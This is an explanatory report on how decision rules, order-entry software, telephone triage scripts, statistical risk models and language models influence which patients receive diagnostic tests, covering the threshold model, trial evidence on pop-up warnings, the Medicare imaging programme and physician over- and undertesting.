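# Algorithms that decide on medical tests in hospitals and insurers: safety, clinicians' skills and human oversight

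## What is being decided when a medical test is ordered?

A diagnostic test is a procedure that gives evidence about whether a patient has a disease, such as a blood count, a CT scan, a biopsy or a treadmill test with electrodes on the chest. Doctors used to decide more or less alone whether a particular patient should have a test, but hospitals and health insurers now hand part of that decision to software. The simplest software applies a decision rule, which is a fixed checklist or score used to decide whether to test or treat. A risk model estimates one patient's chance of an outcome from statistics on past patients. Hospitals have also begun to try language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can read a case and propose questions, tests and diagnoses.

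Any of these decisions can lead to overtesting, which means testing patients who are unlikely to benefit, or undertesting, which means failing to test patients who probably would. A system that reduces one will often increase the other, so it helps to know the consequences of each.

### Why a test is a gamble

A patient who is not tested may go home with a deadly disease. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimate that missed and late diagnoses kill 371,000 Americans a year and permanently disable 424,000, a total of about 795,000. They multiplied the number of new cases of each dangerous disease by the share that doctors miss or catch late. That share ranges from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses, with strokes at 17.5%. The plausible range for the total is 598,000 to just over a million, and a stricter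 way of counting cases lowers the estimate to 549,000. Not every missed diagnosis results from a failure to order a test, since a doctor can order the right scan and misread it.

The same estimate deliberately leaves out the harm from testing too much, some of which is physical. Americans had about 93 million CT scans in 2023, and *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (2025) projects that the radiation will eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. It will never be possible to identify which cancers these are. The figure comes from models of radiation dose, and it ranges from 80,000 to 127,000 under other assumptions.

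Tests can also cause harm through the care that follows them. A false alarm sends a healthy person on to further procedures, and a scan can turn up something unrelated to the reason for doing it. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked 376 American internists about the cascades of follow-up care that such chance findings set off. Of these doctors, 77% had seen a chance finding lead to a new invasive test, and about half had seen one lead to a hospital stay. Most (87%) said cascades had harmed their patients, usually through worry, the burden of treatment or cost; 16% reported physical harm. But 91% had also seen a cascade uncover something important, and 59% had seen one uncover a cancer. These percentages are rough, because they rely on doctors' recollections and fewer than half of those invited replied. They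 do explain why a doctor can remember both a scan that saved someone and one that led to months of needless trouble, and draw opposite lessons from them.

The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that misdiagnosis, underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis together account for 17.5% of health spending in a typical member country.

### What a result can tell

How much a test result means depends on three numbers. Pre-test probability is the chance, judged before the test, that the patient has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The false-negative rate is one minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity.

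Suppose 1,000 patients with a pre-test probability of 10% are given a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Of the 100 who have the disease, the test flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 900 who do not, it flags 180 and clears 720. A flagged patient therefore has a one in three chance of having the disease (90 out of 270), and a cleared patient has a chance of about one in 70.

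When 1,000 patients with a pre-test probability of 2% take the same test, it flags 18 who are ill and 196 who are well, so a positive result means only an 8.4% chance of disease. The test is as accurate as before, but whether it is a good test depends on which patients take it.

### The threshold model

In 1980 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, turned this into a rule for action. Their paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derives two probabilities of disease that divide patients into those to leave alone, those to test and those to treat without testing. These thresholds depend on the accuracy of the test, the benefit of treating someone who is ill (B), the harm of treating someone who is not (R) and the harm of the test itself (T). B, R and T must be measured on the same scale, such as money or days of healthy life.

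Without a test, treatment is worthwhile when its expected benefit to the ill outweighs its expected harm to the well. If B is the benefit of treating an ill patient and R is the harm of treating a well one, the two balance when the probability of illness is R / (R + B). With B = 50 and R = 5, that is 5/55, or 9.1%. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if the result is likely to influence what happens to the patient, which here means that the result must be able to move the probability across this threshold. For the patients at 2%, a positive result raises the probability only to 8.4%, so a sensible doctor would withhold treatment whatever the result, and the test would be useless even if it were free and painless.

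Real tests do cost something, so the model compares testing with the best alternative. For a patient at low risk the alternative is to do nothing. Testing then brings B to the ill patients it flags and R to the healthy patients it flags by mistake, while everyone bears T. Setting the gains equal to the losses and solving for the pre-test probability gives the testing threshold, below which the test is expected to do more harm than good:

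testing threshold = (false-positive rate × R + T) / (false-positive rate × R + sensitivity × B)

For a patient at high risk the alternative is to treat straight away. Here a test spares the healthy patients it clears a needless treatment, but it also withholds treatment from the ill patients it misses, and again everyone bears T. The balance point is the treatment threshold, above which it is better to treat at once than to test first. (Pauker and Kassirer called it the "test-treatment" threshold.)

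treatment threshold = (specificity × R − T) / (specificity × R + false-negative rate × B)

If the invented test has a harm of T = 0.5, the testing threshold is (0.2 × 5 + 0.5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.9 × 50), which is 1.5/46, or about 3.3%. The treatment threshold is (0.8 × 5 − 0.5) / (0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 50), which is 3.5/9, or about 39%. Testing is the best choice when the probability of disease is between those figures. A patient with a 45% chance of disease should get the treatment without the test, even though the disease is less likely than not, because missing the disease does ten times as much harm as treating someone needlessly, and the test misses one case in ten.

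If the test becomes riskier and nothing else changes, the range closes from both ends:

| Harm of the test (T) | Testing threshold | Treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 39% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 22% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 11% |

The two thresholds meet at 9.1% when the test's harm is about 3.2, and if the harm is any greater, nobody should have the test. Böttcher and Felder (2025) show in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that the range between the thresholds narrows whenever a test becomes more costly or more harmful.

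In English cancer guidance, the level of risk that justifies testing depends on the test. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, decided in 2015 that a cancer risk of 3% warrants urgent investigation. For bowel, lung and ovarian cancer, it supports testing below 3% when a family doctor can use a stool test, a chest X-ray or a blood test.

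The model considers one disease at a time and a test with two possible results. Böttcher and Felder point out that its original form also assumes B and R are the same for every patient. Of these simplifications, the last causes the most trouble when software applies the thresholds.

### Probability and values

The formulas mix two kinds of number. One is the pre-test probability, which is a matter of fact, or at least of evidence. Data from past patients can be used to estimate it, and a risk model can supply it. Böttcher and Felder note that an individual estimate from a regression model can be used directly in their equations. Doctors often misjudge these probabilities, so there is an obvious case for letting software help.

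B, R and T also depend on value judgements. Data can show how often a treatment causes nausea, but not how much nausea a given chance of survival is worth. If a second patient dreads needless treatment twice as much as the first, R is 10 and the thresholds for the same test become 5.3% and 58%. At a pre-test probability of 4%, the first patient should have the test and the second should not, even though a perfect risk model would give both the same 4%.

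People differ widely in when they want a test or referral. In the survey behind *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 87% of participants said they would want a cancer test at a risk of 1%, well below the level NICE chose. In *Quantifying patient preferences for symptomatic breast clinic referral*, by contrast, watchful waiting was a better choice than referral for 25 of 35 women once the analysis included each woman's preferences. The first study used a yes-or-no question about a hypothetical test and the second used a formal decision analysis, so the method may explain part of the difference.

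Professionals given identical facts disagree as well. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, had groups of postgraduate students, most of them qualified doctors, divide 100 points between the harms of acting wrongly and the harms of wrongly holding back. On when to switch an HIV patient to second-line drugs, one group set a threshold of 24% and another 46%. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups settled near 50% after discussing the harms, but their choices on sample cases implied about 36%. The groups were small, but if people's stated weights and actual choices differ like this, it is unclear which a programmer should copy.

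Any fixed threshold settles such questions for everyone. NICE lowered its threshold from about 5% to 3% as a compromise. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* describes a balance between the benefit of investigating more patients and the danger of overwhelming clinics or over-investigating. Most British cancer referral guidelines use such thresholds, as Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) observe in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* NICE at least published its threshold and its reasons, so people who disagree can challenge them directly.

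A language model may have no explicit number that governs when it recommends a test. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two case descriptions and had them score their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). With no patient preference stated, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When Basu added a sentence about what the patient wanted, every model acknowledged the preference every time, but the scores moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The study is a pilot, with only two cases and one run of each, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. Still, a hospital that chooses one model over another may be changing its testing policy without knowing it.

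Facts and values are also harder to separate than the formulas suggest. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood sample. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it for whether the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to make the estimate more accurate, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. Choosing an equation therefore meant deciding what it should do well, and a national task force recommended a version without race.

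### Who decides, and how much the software decides

Three parties can decide whether a patient gets a test. The clinician sees the patient and orders the test. The hospital can influence that order through clinical decision support, which is software in the patient record that advises on, prompts or blocks orders. The insurer can refuse to pay, usually through prior authorization, a requirement that it approve a test or treatment beforehand. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* reports that insurers have begun to automate these approvals and that patients and clinicians have sued over the results.

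The people involved in a medical decision could all accept the same probabilities and still disagree about what to do, because they value the outcomes differently. Yu and colleagues describe a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose family is considering growth hormone. The specialist weighs two years of daily injections and rare side effects against little or no extra height. The boy may think gaining two centimetres is well worth it, but whoever pays may not.

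Whoever holds the decision can then delegate more or less of it to software. There are four degrees.

- **The software advises.** A message gives the patient's risk as 6% and suggests a scan. The clinician can ignore it at no cost.
- **The software sets the default.** The scan is already ticked, or unticked, when the clinician opens the order form, and changing it takes a deliberate act.
- **The software blocks or delays an order.** The scan cannot go ahead until the clinician types a reason, rings a colleague or gets the insurer's approval.
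- **The software acts alone.** It is then an autonomous system, one whose decision takes effect without a person reviewing that case first.

The last of these can be simple. Laboratories have long had machines that automatically run a second blood test when the first result crosses a set limit. How much software decides has little to do with how sophisticated it is, since a crude checklist can act alone while a very capable language model can be limited to giving advice.

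Under the other three arrangements there can be a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. It is less certain how much that person really decides, since a clinician with forty patients to see may leave every default unchanged. A badly chosen block is likely to cause undertesting, while a box wrongly ticked in advance is likely to cause overtesting.

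When hospitals delegate testing decisions to a model, one set of values can also affect many more patients. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to leading language models and to a panel of physicians. Most of the models had priorities within the physicians' range, but each tended to repeat its answer when asked the same dilemma again, even on cases that split the physicians sharply. In a hospital where twenty doctors disagree about when to scan, a patient who dislikes one doctor's answer can ask another. If all twenty rely on the same model, the second opinion will probably match the first.

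## How do fixed rules and scripts decide who gets a test?

Under a decision rule, the same answers always lead to the same action. Some rules are short enough to fit on a pocket card. Hospitals build others into the software doctors use to order tests, and in call centres, staff without a medical qualification read rules out over the telephone.

### The Ottawa ankle rules, step by step

Only about 15% of people who go to an emergency department with an acute ankle injury have a fracture that matters, but hospitals have tended to X-ray nearly all of them. In the early 1990s, Canadian emergency doctors led by Ian Stiell developed the Ottawa ankle rules to identify patients who can safely skip an X-ray.

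Suppose a woman of 30 has stumbled off a kerb and her ankle hurts. The clinician first checks that the rules cover her. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* (Tajmir, Raja and colleagues, 2017) lists the main exclusions, including patients who are under 18, pregnant, not fully alert or badly hurt elsewhere, and those whose injury is more than ten days old. None of these applies to her, so the clinician presses on the bony knob on each side of the ankle, at the tip and along the back edge of the lowest six centimetres of the bone. If the bone is tender on either side, she gets an X-ray. If it is not, the clinician asks whether she could take four steps straight after the injury and whether she can take four now. If she could not do so either time, she gets an X-ray. Otherwise, she does not. A similar set of questions covers the middle of the foot.

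To derive the rules, Stiell's team had doctors record 32 findings in 750 injured adults and compared the records with the X-ray results. A statistical procedure then repeatedly split the patients by whichever finding best separated those with significant fractures from the rest. The final rules leave out swelling, although it worries patients a good deal. The team wanted to miss no significant fracture and accepted that some X-rays would be needless. In terms of the threshold model, they treated a missed fracture as far worse than a needless X-ray.

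A rule usually looks good on the patients used to derive it, so other researchers have to test it on new ones. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) tested the rules on 200 patients. They caught all 37 fractures and had a specificity of 40.5%, so they would have spared about 66 people an X-ray. But catching all 37 fractures is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, so a study of this size cannot establish that a rule is safe. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle and mid-foot* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) pooled 27 studies and found that the rules had missed a fracture in 47 of more than 15,000 patients, or 0.3%.

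If the true sensitivity is, say, 98% and the specificity is the figure from Iran, a patient with a 15% chance of a fracture has a less than 1% chance if the rules clear them and about a 23% chance if the rules flag them. The rules are therefore good at excluding a fracture but poor at confirming one, and *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a tool for exclusion. When Stiell's team introduced the rules at one Canadian hospital, ankle X-rays fell by 28%, while they rose by 2% at a comparison hospital.

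### Putting rules into the order form

A rule on a pocket card only helps if the doctor consults it. Tajmir and colleagues cite a 2001 survey in which 96% of American physicians knew of the Ottawa rules but only 31% said they used them always or most of the time. Hospitals have responded by putting rules into the ordering software, where doctors can hardly avoid them.

Some of these methods, such as order sets, change only what the doctor sees first. An order set is a prepared list of tests for a situation such as chest pain or admission to hospital, with some tests already selected. Laboratories also run automatic second tests, called reflex tests. A laboratory might measure thyroid-stimulating hormone, then measure the thyroid's own hormones only if the first result is out of range.

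Other methods interrupt. A duplicate-order warning tells the doctor that the patient has recently had the same test. A soft stop is a warning that the doctor can override, and a hard stop is one that the doctor cannot. Hughes and Jackups, in *Clinical Decision Support for Laboratory Testing*, judge that hard stops reduce inappropriate orders more than soft stops do, but that a badly designed one can delay care a patient needs. They also give figures for several quieter changes:

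| Change to the ordering software | Result |
|---|---|
| Taking a vitamin D test off non-specialists' lists of favourite orders | Inappropriate orders fell from 44% to 30% |
| Swapping the order of two vitamin D tests in the search results | Orders for one of them fell by 90% |
| Asking about symptoms and risk factors before a test for the gut infection *C. difficile* | Orders fell by 41% |
| Requiring a risk score before a test for a reaction to the blood thinner heparin | Inappropriate tests fell from 66% to 56% |
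| Offering order sets for common problems in primary care | Inappropriate tests fell from 62% to 42% |

The order-set result is the most reliable of these because it comes from a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patients. A 41% fall in orders, by contrast, does not show how many of the tests no longer ordered would have been useful.

Having the rule on the screen does not guarantee less testing. Tajmir and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians at an urgent care centre to order ankle and foot X-rays with or without the Ottawa rules built into the ordering software. Recorded compliance with the ankle rules was 93% with the software and 62% without it, but the clinicians with the software X-rayed the ankle in 64% of visits, against 49% for the others. Chance may explain part of this difference, because only 26 clinicians saw eligible patients and those in the software group happened to see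 about twice as many fractures. The compliance figure is also uncertain. When a researcher checked 158 charts from the software group, most of the doctors' notes had too little detail to confirm what the doctors had entered on the order form.

### What happened when trials tested the warnings

Choosing Wisely is an American campaign, launched in 2012, in which medical societies list tests and treatments that their own members overuse. These lists seem well suited to pop-up warnings. *Interruptive Electronic Alerts for Choosing Wisely Recommendations* (Ho, Aikens and colleagues, 2022) reports five simultaneous cluster-randomised trials, which assigned whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to have the warnings or not. The warnings covered a blood test for prostate cancer (PSA), vitamin D tests, ultrasound of the neck arteries, tests for human papillomavirus and the treatment of sinusitis.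 In each trial, five clinics saw the pop-up and five did not.

None of the five warnings detectably changed the number of unwanted orders, though with ten clinics per trial, a small effect could have been missed. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers found that doctors who had seen the warning about PSA tests in men set it off again far less often than doctors at the comparison clinics. Some of them may have learned from the warning, but a finding from an unplanned analysis needs to be tested in a new trial.

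A warning about repeat HbA1c tests at the hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) did much better. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, so repeating it within 30 days is rarely worthwhile. In *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had the record system randomise each patient when a doctor began a repeat order. For 172 of the 333 patients, the doctor saw a pop-up with the date and result of the last test. Doctors then signed 18 orders for these patients (10%), compared with 104 for the other 161 (65%).

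Two features of the UCLA pop-up probably explain the difference from Choosing Wisely. It showed doctors a fact about the patient that they may not have known, whereas doctors have usually already heard the general advice about vitamin D. It also removed the order by default, so a hurried doctor who clicked through ended up not testing. The trial lasted three months and measured orders, not patients' health, although skipping a repeat of a recent blood test is unlikely to hurt many people.

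Expensive scans are harder to write rules for, because whether a scan is appropriate depends on why the doctor wants it. Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, tested a leading product at the largest health system in Wisconsin. The software draws mainly on guidelines from the American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional body. A doctor picks a scan and then a reason from a fixed list. The software looks up the scan and reason, together with the patient's age and sex, and returns a score from 1 to 9 that a committee of experts has agreed on. For most of the trial, a pop-up appeared if the score was below 7 and a better-scoring alternative existed. The original order stood unless the doctor changed it.

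The researchers randomly gave the pop-ups to half of 3,511 clinicians and counted orders for a year. Clinicians without them ordered an average of 17 of the targeted scans each, and the pop-ups reduced that by 1.1, or about 6%. The total number of expensive scans did not change significantly, though a fall of about 5% is within the margin of error. One reason the effect was so small is that, for the average clinician, 69% of the pop-ups offered at least one other expensive scan as an alternative. *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, a review of the field, describes a similar result from another randomised trial, in which the share of appropriate CT and MRI orders rose from 77.0% to 80.1% while the number of scans stayed much the same.

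Earlier studies had found much larger effects. Doyle and colleagues list several before-and-after comparisons of hospitals that installed such software, in which questionable scans fell by 50 to 80%. Hospitals tend to install the software while also trying to cut scanning in other ways, and a before-and-after comparison counts the effect of those other efforts as the software's. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found the same pattern in drug warnings: 50 of 56 before-and-after or time-series studies reported better prescribing, but only 8 of 13 randomised trials did.

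Studies that use written cases can also make a rule look more effective than it is in practice. Gimbel, Pirrallo and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of clinical decision rules, patient cost and malpractice information*, asked 167 clinicians whether they would order a CT scan for a patient with a head injury. After they read the Canadian CT head rule, the share who would order a scan fell from 67% to 46%. But clinicians answering a questionnaire don't face an anxious patient or the risk of being sued for a wrong decision.

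The largest recent test took place in German university hospitals and used a European version of the ACR's criteria. Morton's *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* reports the results for 26 departments, half of which got the software. Inappropriate requests fell from 7.6% to 6.4% in the departments with the software and from 6.3% to 5.2% in those without, so the software had no measurable effect. Every participating department chose to stop using it. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests* notes that the researchers had expected about 20% of requests to be inappropriate. The starting level was near 7%, which left few inappropriate requests for the software to prevent.

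### The Medicare imaging programme

Meanwhile, an American law of 2014 said that doctors must consult approved software of this kind before ordering a CT, MRI or similar scan for a patient on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The software would advise whether the scan was appropriate. According to the ACR (2023), Congress meant this as an alternative to prior authorization. Doctors would remain free to ignore the advice, but Medicare would record who often did so and could make those doctors seek approval in advance.

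The same year, *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) reported on a Medicare-sponsored trial of the software. Ordering patterns changed only slightly, and the software could not rate many of the orders. Doyle and colleagues put the unrated share at about two-thirds.

The programme stopped because of problems with billing. The law required the bill for a scan to carry proof that the doctor who ordered it had consulted the software. A different doctor often performs the scan and bills for it, so a radiologist could lose the fee because a colleague had not consulted the software. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a test period without penalties in January 2020. In July 2022 it postponed the penalties indefinitely, after the hospitals' trade association, AHA (2022), had lobbied for a delay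 since the previous year. From January 2024 it paused the programme and rescinded the programme's regulations. CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2024) explains that the agency had "exhausted all reasonable options" for checking every claim in real time, as the law required.

Specialists who order many scans were delighted when Medicare dropped the requirement. In Cardiovascular Business' *Medicare drops AUC requirement for advanced imaging, ASNC celebrates*, the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology calls the requirement "an unneeded burden". Radiologists want the programme back, and a bill called the ROOT Act would revive it with a different way of collecting the data. AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act* reports that House members added the ROOT Act to a wider bill on Medicare payment in July 2026.

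The argument for revival rests largely on savings, and estimates of those vary widely. CMS once expected to save $700 million a year, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. The ACR (2026) cites a projection that the ROOT Act would save Medicare about $2 billion over ten years, or about $200 million a year. Saving even the lower amount would require doctors to order fewer or cheaper scans, and the Wisconsin trial found no clear fall in the total. The ACR has an interest in the outcome because its guidelines supply much of what the software recommends.

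### Scripts on the telephone

Telephone triage software, unlike hospital prompts, guides someone who has not examined the patient. People in England who need urgent medical help can ring NHS 111, where a trained call handler with no clinical qualification usually answers. The handler reads out questions from NHS Pathways, the health service's own triage software, and enters the replies.

The script first checks for immediate threats to life, such as difficulty breathing or heavy bleeding. It then works through the possible causes of the caller's main symptom, from the most dangerous to the least. As soon as an answer fails to rule out a dangerous cause, the questions stop and the software assigns a type of care and a time limit. The caller may get an ambulance, or advice to go to an emergency department within the hour, to see a family doctor that day or to manage at home. The script does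 not diagnose callers, but it determines who reaches a place where tests are done, so a caller who stays at home will not have a blood sample taken. The handler can bring in a nurse or paramedic, but otherwise the answers determine the outcome.

Because nobody can feel a caller's abdomen or see a rash over the phone, the script's designers have to build in caution, which sends some people to hospital needlessly. Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites*, compared four areas that tried the service with three that did not. Emergency ambulance incidents rose by 2.9% where the service operated, and visits to emergency departments did not fall. Anderson and Roland (2015), in *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred to emergency departments by NHS 111 call handlers*, looked at callers whom the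 script had provisionally sent to an emergency department. Family doctors who reviewed the cases wanted only about a quarter of these callers to go. The doctors often disagreed with the script, but this does not prove that they were right about the rest.

The script can also miss an emergency. William Mead, a one-year-old in Cornwall, died of sepsis in December 2014 after his mother rang NHS 111 and the call did not lead to urgent care. The coroner found that he might have survived if he had gone to hospital. NHS England concluded in a 2016 report that the script was too crude to pick up the signs of sepsis, and that a doctor or nurse on the line would probably have recognised his cries as those of a child in distress. It also said that call handlers needed training in when to probe further and when to fetch a clinician. Doctors who saw William in the preceding weeks had also missed how ill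 he was, so the case does not show that replacing the script with doctors would have been enough.

Making the script more sensitive to sepsis would catch more children like William, but it would also send more children with ordinary fevers to hospital. Rewording the script cannot remove that trade-off, because callers often give the same answers for both groups of children.

### Cookbook medicine

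Doctors who dislike such systems call them "cookbook medicine". They object that a rule leaves out any detail it wasn't written to cover, while a good clinician would notice an unusual one that could change the decision. For example, the handler could hear William's cry but had nowhere to record it.

*Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* (Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German trial in which the software's list of reasons for a scan omitted some of the most common, such as a check-up after an operation, and lacked scores for many cancer patients. At one hospital, where doctors could type their reasons freely, the software could score only about 16% of nearly 43,000 requests, and the researchers dropped that hospital from the trial. When the right reason is missing from the list, a doctor who must pick the closest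 one will get advice that doesn't fit the patient.

Defenders of rules reply that much of what doctors call judgement is just variation between them, as with the postgraduates who disagreed about when to switch HIV drugs. Patients gain nothing when their care depends on which doctor is on duty, and a written rule at least treats similar cases the same way.

People can also inspect a rule, correct it and roll out the correction to every hospital at once, which they can't do with a senior doctor's hunches. Anyone can look up that a CT scan of the head scores 3 for "headache" and 9 for "thunderclap headache", a sudden and violent pain that may mean bleeding in the brain, and question whether one word should matter so much. Doyle and colleagues worried that doctors would pick the stronger word to avoid the pop-up, but found no sign of this. In Germany, Kroencke and colleagues added missing reasons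 to the list, and local experts wrote new scores for common cancers.

Both sides can be right about different patients, so the dispute depends on whether doctors who depart from a rule usually have relevant information that the rule leaves out. In the UCLA trial, doctors pressed the button marked "lab still needed" 34 times. One explained that the patient had received a new pancreas, which is a good reason to distrust an old blood-sugar result. But in 16 of the 34 cases nobody signed the order, which suggests that the test was not urgent.

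A much larger study, *Choosing Wisely Clinical Decision Support Adherence and Associated Inpatient Outcomes* (2018), compared stays at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, in which doctors obeyed every Choosing Wisely warning with stays in which they obeyed none. The second group made up 94% of the 26,424 stays. Its costs were 7.3% higher and its odds of complications 29% higher, after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. But the patients in that group were sicker to begin with, and the adjustment may not have captured all of the difference. Doctors are also most likely to have a good reason to ignore a general rule when a patient is very sick, so the figures could mean that ignoring the warnings led to worse outcomes, or that doctors ignored them for patients who were already likely to do worse.

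## Do statistical risk models choose patients for testing better than doctors do?

When doctors overrule a checklist, researchers can't easily tell whether the doctors knew something it left out. Risk models make this easier to study because they estimate every patient's risk. Researchers can identify patients with a high predicted risk whom doctors did not test, then find out what happened to them. The most thorough study of this kind, on heart attacks, suggests that doctors give many tests to the wrong people. Trials in working hospitals have since shown that a model can help direct tests to better candidates, but fewer have shown that patients end up healthier.

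### How a risk model for testing works

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, built a model that estimates the chance that an emergency patient has a new blockage in the arteries feeding the heart, the usual cause of a heart attack. They used 16,405 inputs, all available before the doctor decided on a test, including the patient's age and sex, the main symptom a nurse recorded on arrival, and two years of earlier diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results. They left out everything staff recorded later in the visit. A doctor may finish writing notes after the test result is in, and a model that used those notes would appear to predict heart attacks the doctor had already found.

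The model also needs a target, the outcome it estimates. The definitive test for a blockage is cardiac catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries, injects dye and looks at them on X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, often exercise on a treadmill while a machine monitors the heart. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted either test as positive if the patient received a stent (a small metal tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery within ten days. Their target is therefore a treatment decision, used as a proxy for a blockage.

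A computer then fits the model by looking for combinations of inputs that go with a positive test. With thousands of inputs and only about 5,200 tested visits to learn from, a model can easily pick up chance patterns in those patients. The researchers therefore fitted it to three-quarters of the patients and judged it on the remaining quarter, the held-out sample. They sorted the tested patients in that sample into ten groups by predicted risk, and the share with a positive test rose from 1% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest.

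Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn a risk into a decision. In the threshold model, the right cut-off is the testing threshold, but developers often use a statistical criterion instead. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a model for detecting weak hearts. They chose a cut-off that balanced sensitivity and specificity and kept false alarms to a level they considered acceptable. At that cut-off, the model flagged 72% of patients with weak hearts and cleared 89% of the others. A hospital that worried more about missed cases could use the same model with a lower cut-off and accept more needless scans.

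### Why researchers can't simply score a model against doctors

Test results exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, so a study can't simply compare how often a model and doctors were right. This problem is known as selective labels. If doctors choose well, the patients they leave untested will be healthier than their records suggest.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records. Thirty look grey and sweaty, so the doctor tests those 30 and finds 15 blockages. The doctor sends the other 70 home, and one of them has a blockage. A model fitted to the test results would give all 100 patients a risk of 50%, although the true figure for the whole group is 16%. It would also imply that the doctor had missed 35 blockages instead of one.

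Mullainathan and Obermeyer found evidence that doctors were using information the researchers' original model did not include. Their held-out sample contained 266 positive tests. If the model's predictions were right for the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, testing those patients would have produced another 2,738 positives, which is implausible. The researchers then added data from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that doctors usually have and research databases usually lack. Among patients who had an ECG, adding it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5%, and for all of the highest-risk patients whom doctors had not tested.

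Filling in the missing results with the model's own predictions does not help, because it assumes that doctors have no useful information that the model lacks, and whether they do is the point in dispute. Mullainathan and Obermeyer observe that, under this assumption, the model can never do worse than the doctor.

The researchers used the model only to find groups of patients who might have received the wrong care, and judged the doctors by what later happened to those groups. They could look at test results for patients who were tested, and at deaths and heart trouble in the following weeks for those who weren't.

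### Too many tests and too few in the same hospital

The study covered 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. It left out patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor outlook for other reasons, such as advanced cancer. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had a stent or surgery.

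To judge whether the tests were worthwhile, the researchers estimated how many years of life each one added. Based on earlier trials, they assumed that prompt treatment reduces the harm of a blockage by a quarter, and they adjusted for each patient's life expectancy. On average, the tests cost $89,714 per life-year, below the $150,000 that American analysts often treat as acceptable. But testing cost about $1.35 million per life-year in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. Of all the tests, 62% cost more than $150,000 per life-year.

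Information that doctors had but that was not in the model cannot explain this result. If doctors had tested low-risk patients because they saw something worrying at the bedside, more of those tests should have been positive. The exact percentage depends on the monetary value placed on a year of life, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from reassuring a patient or from anything else the test might find.

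The evidence of undertesting is less direct. Even in the highest-risk fifth, doctors tested only 38% of patients. The researchers followed untested patients for 30 days and counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and later diagnoses of heart attack or heart damage. Common guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. Among all eligible untested patients, the rate was 1.1%, which is too low to justify testing everyone. But in the two highest of the ten risk groups, which held fewer than 1% of the untested patients, the rate was 8.3%. This may be an undercount, because the hospital's records would not include heart trouble treated at other hospitals.

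A doctor might recognise the danger and still decide against testing because the patient is too frail for a stent or surgery. The researchers had already excluded patients with such reasons on record, but doctors don't record every reason, so they looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG. Any doctor who suspects heart trouble will order one, whether or not the patient could withstand an operation. In this group the rate of events was still 4.3%. The untested high-risk patients were 58 years old on average, about the same age as those who were tested and ten years younger than those with a recorded reason against treatment.

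Stronger evidence comes from a natural experiment, in which chance sorts people much as a trial would. The teams at the hospital's triage desk, where patients first arrive, seem to differ in how readily they raise the possibility of heart trouble, and patients do not choose which team is on duty. The researchers could therefore compare similar patients who came at the same hour and day of the week but during shifts that tested at different rates.

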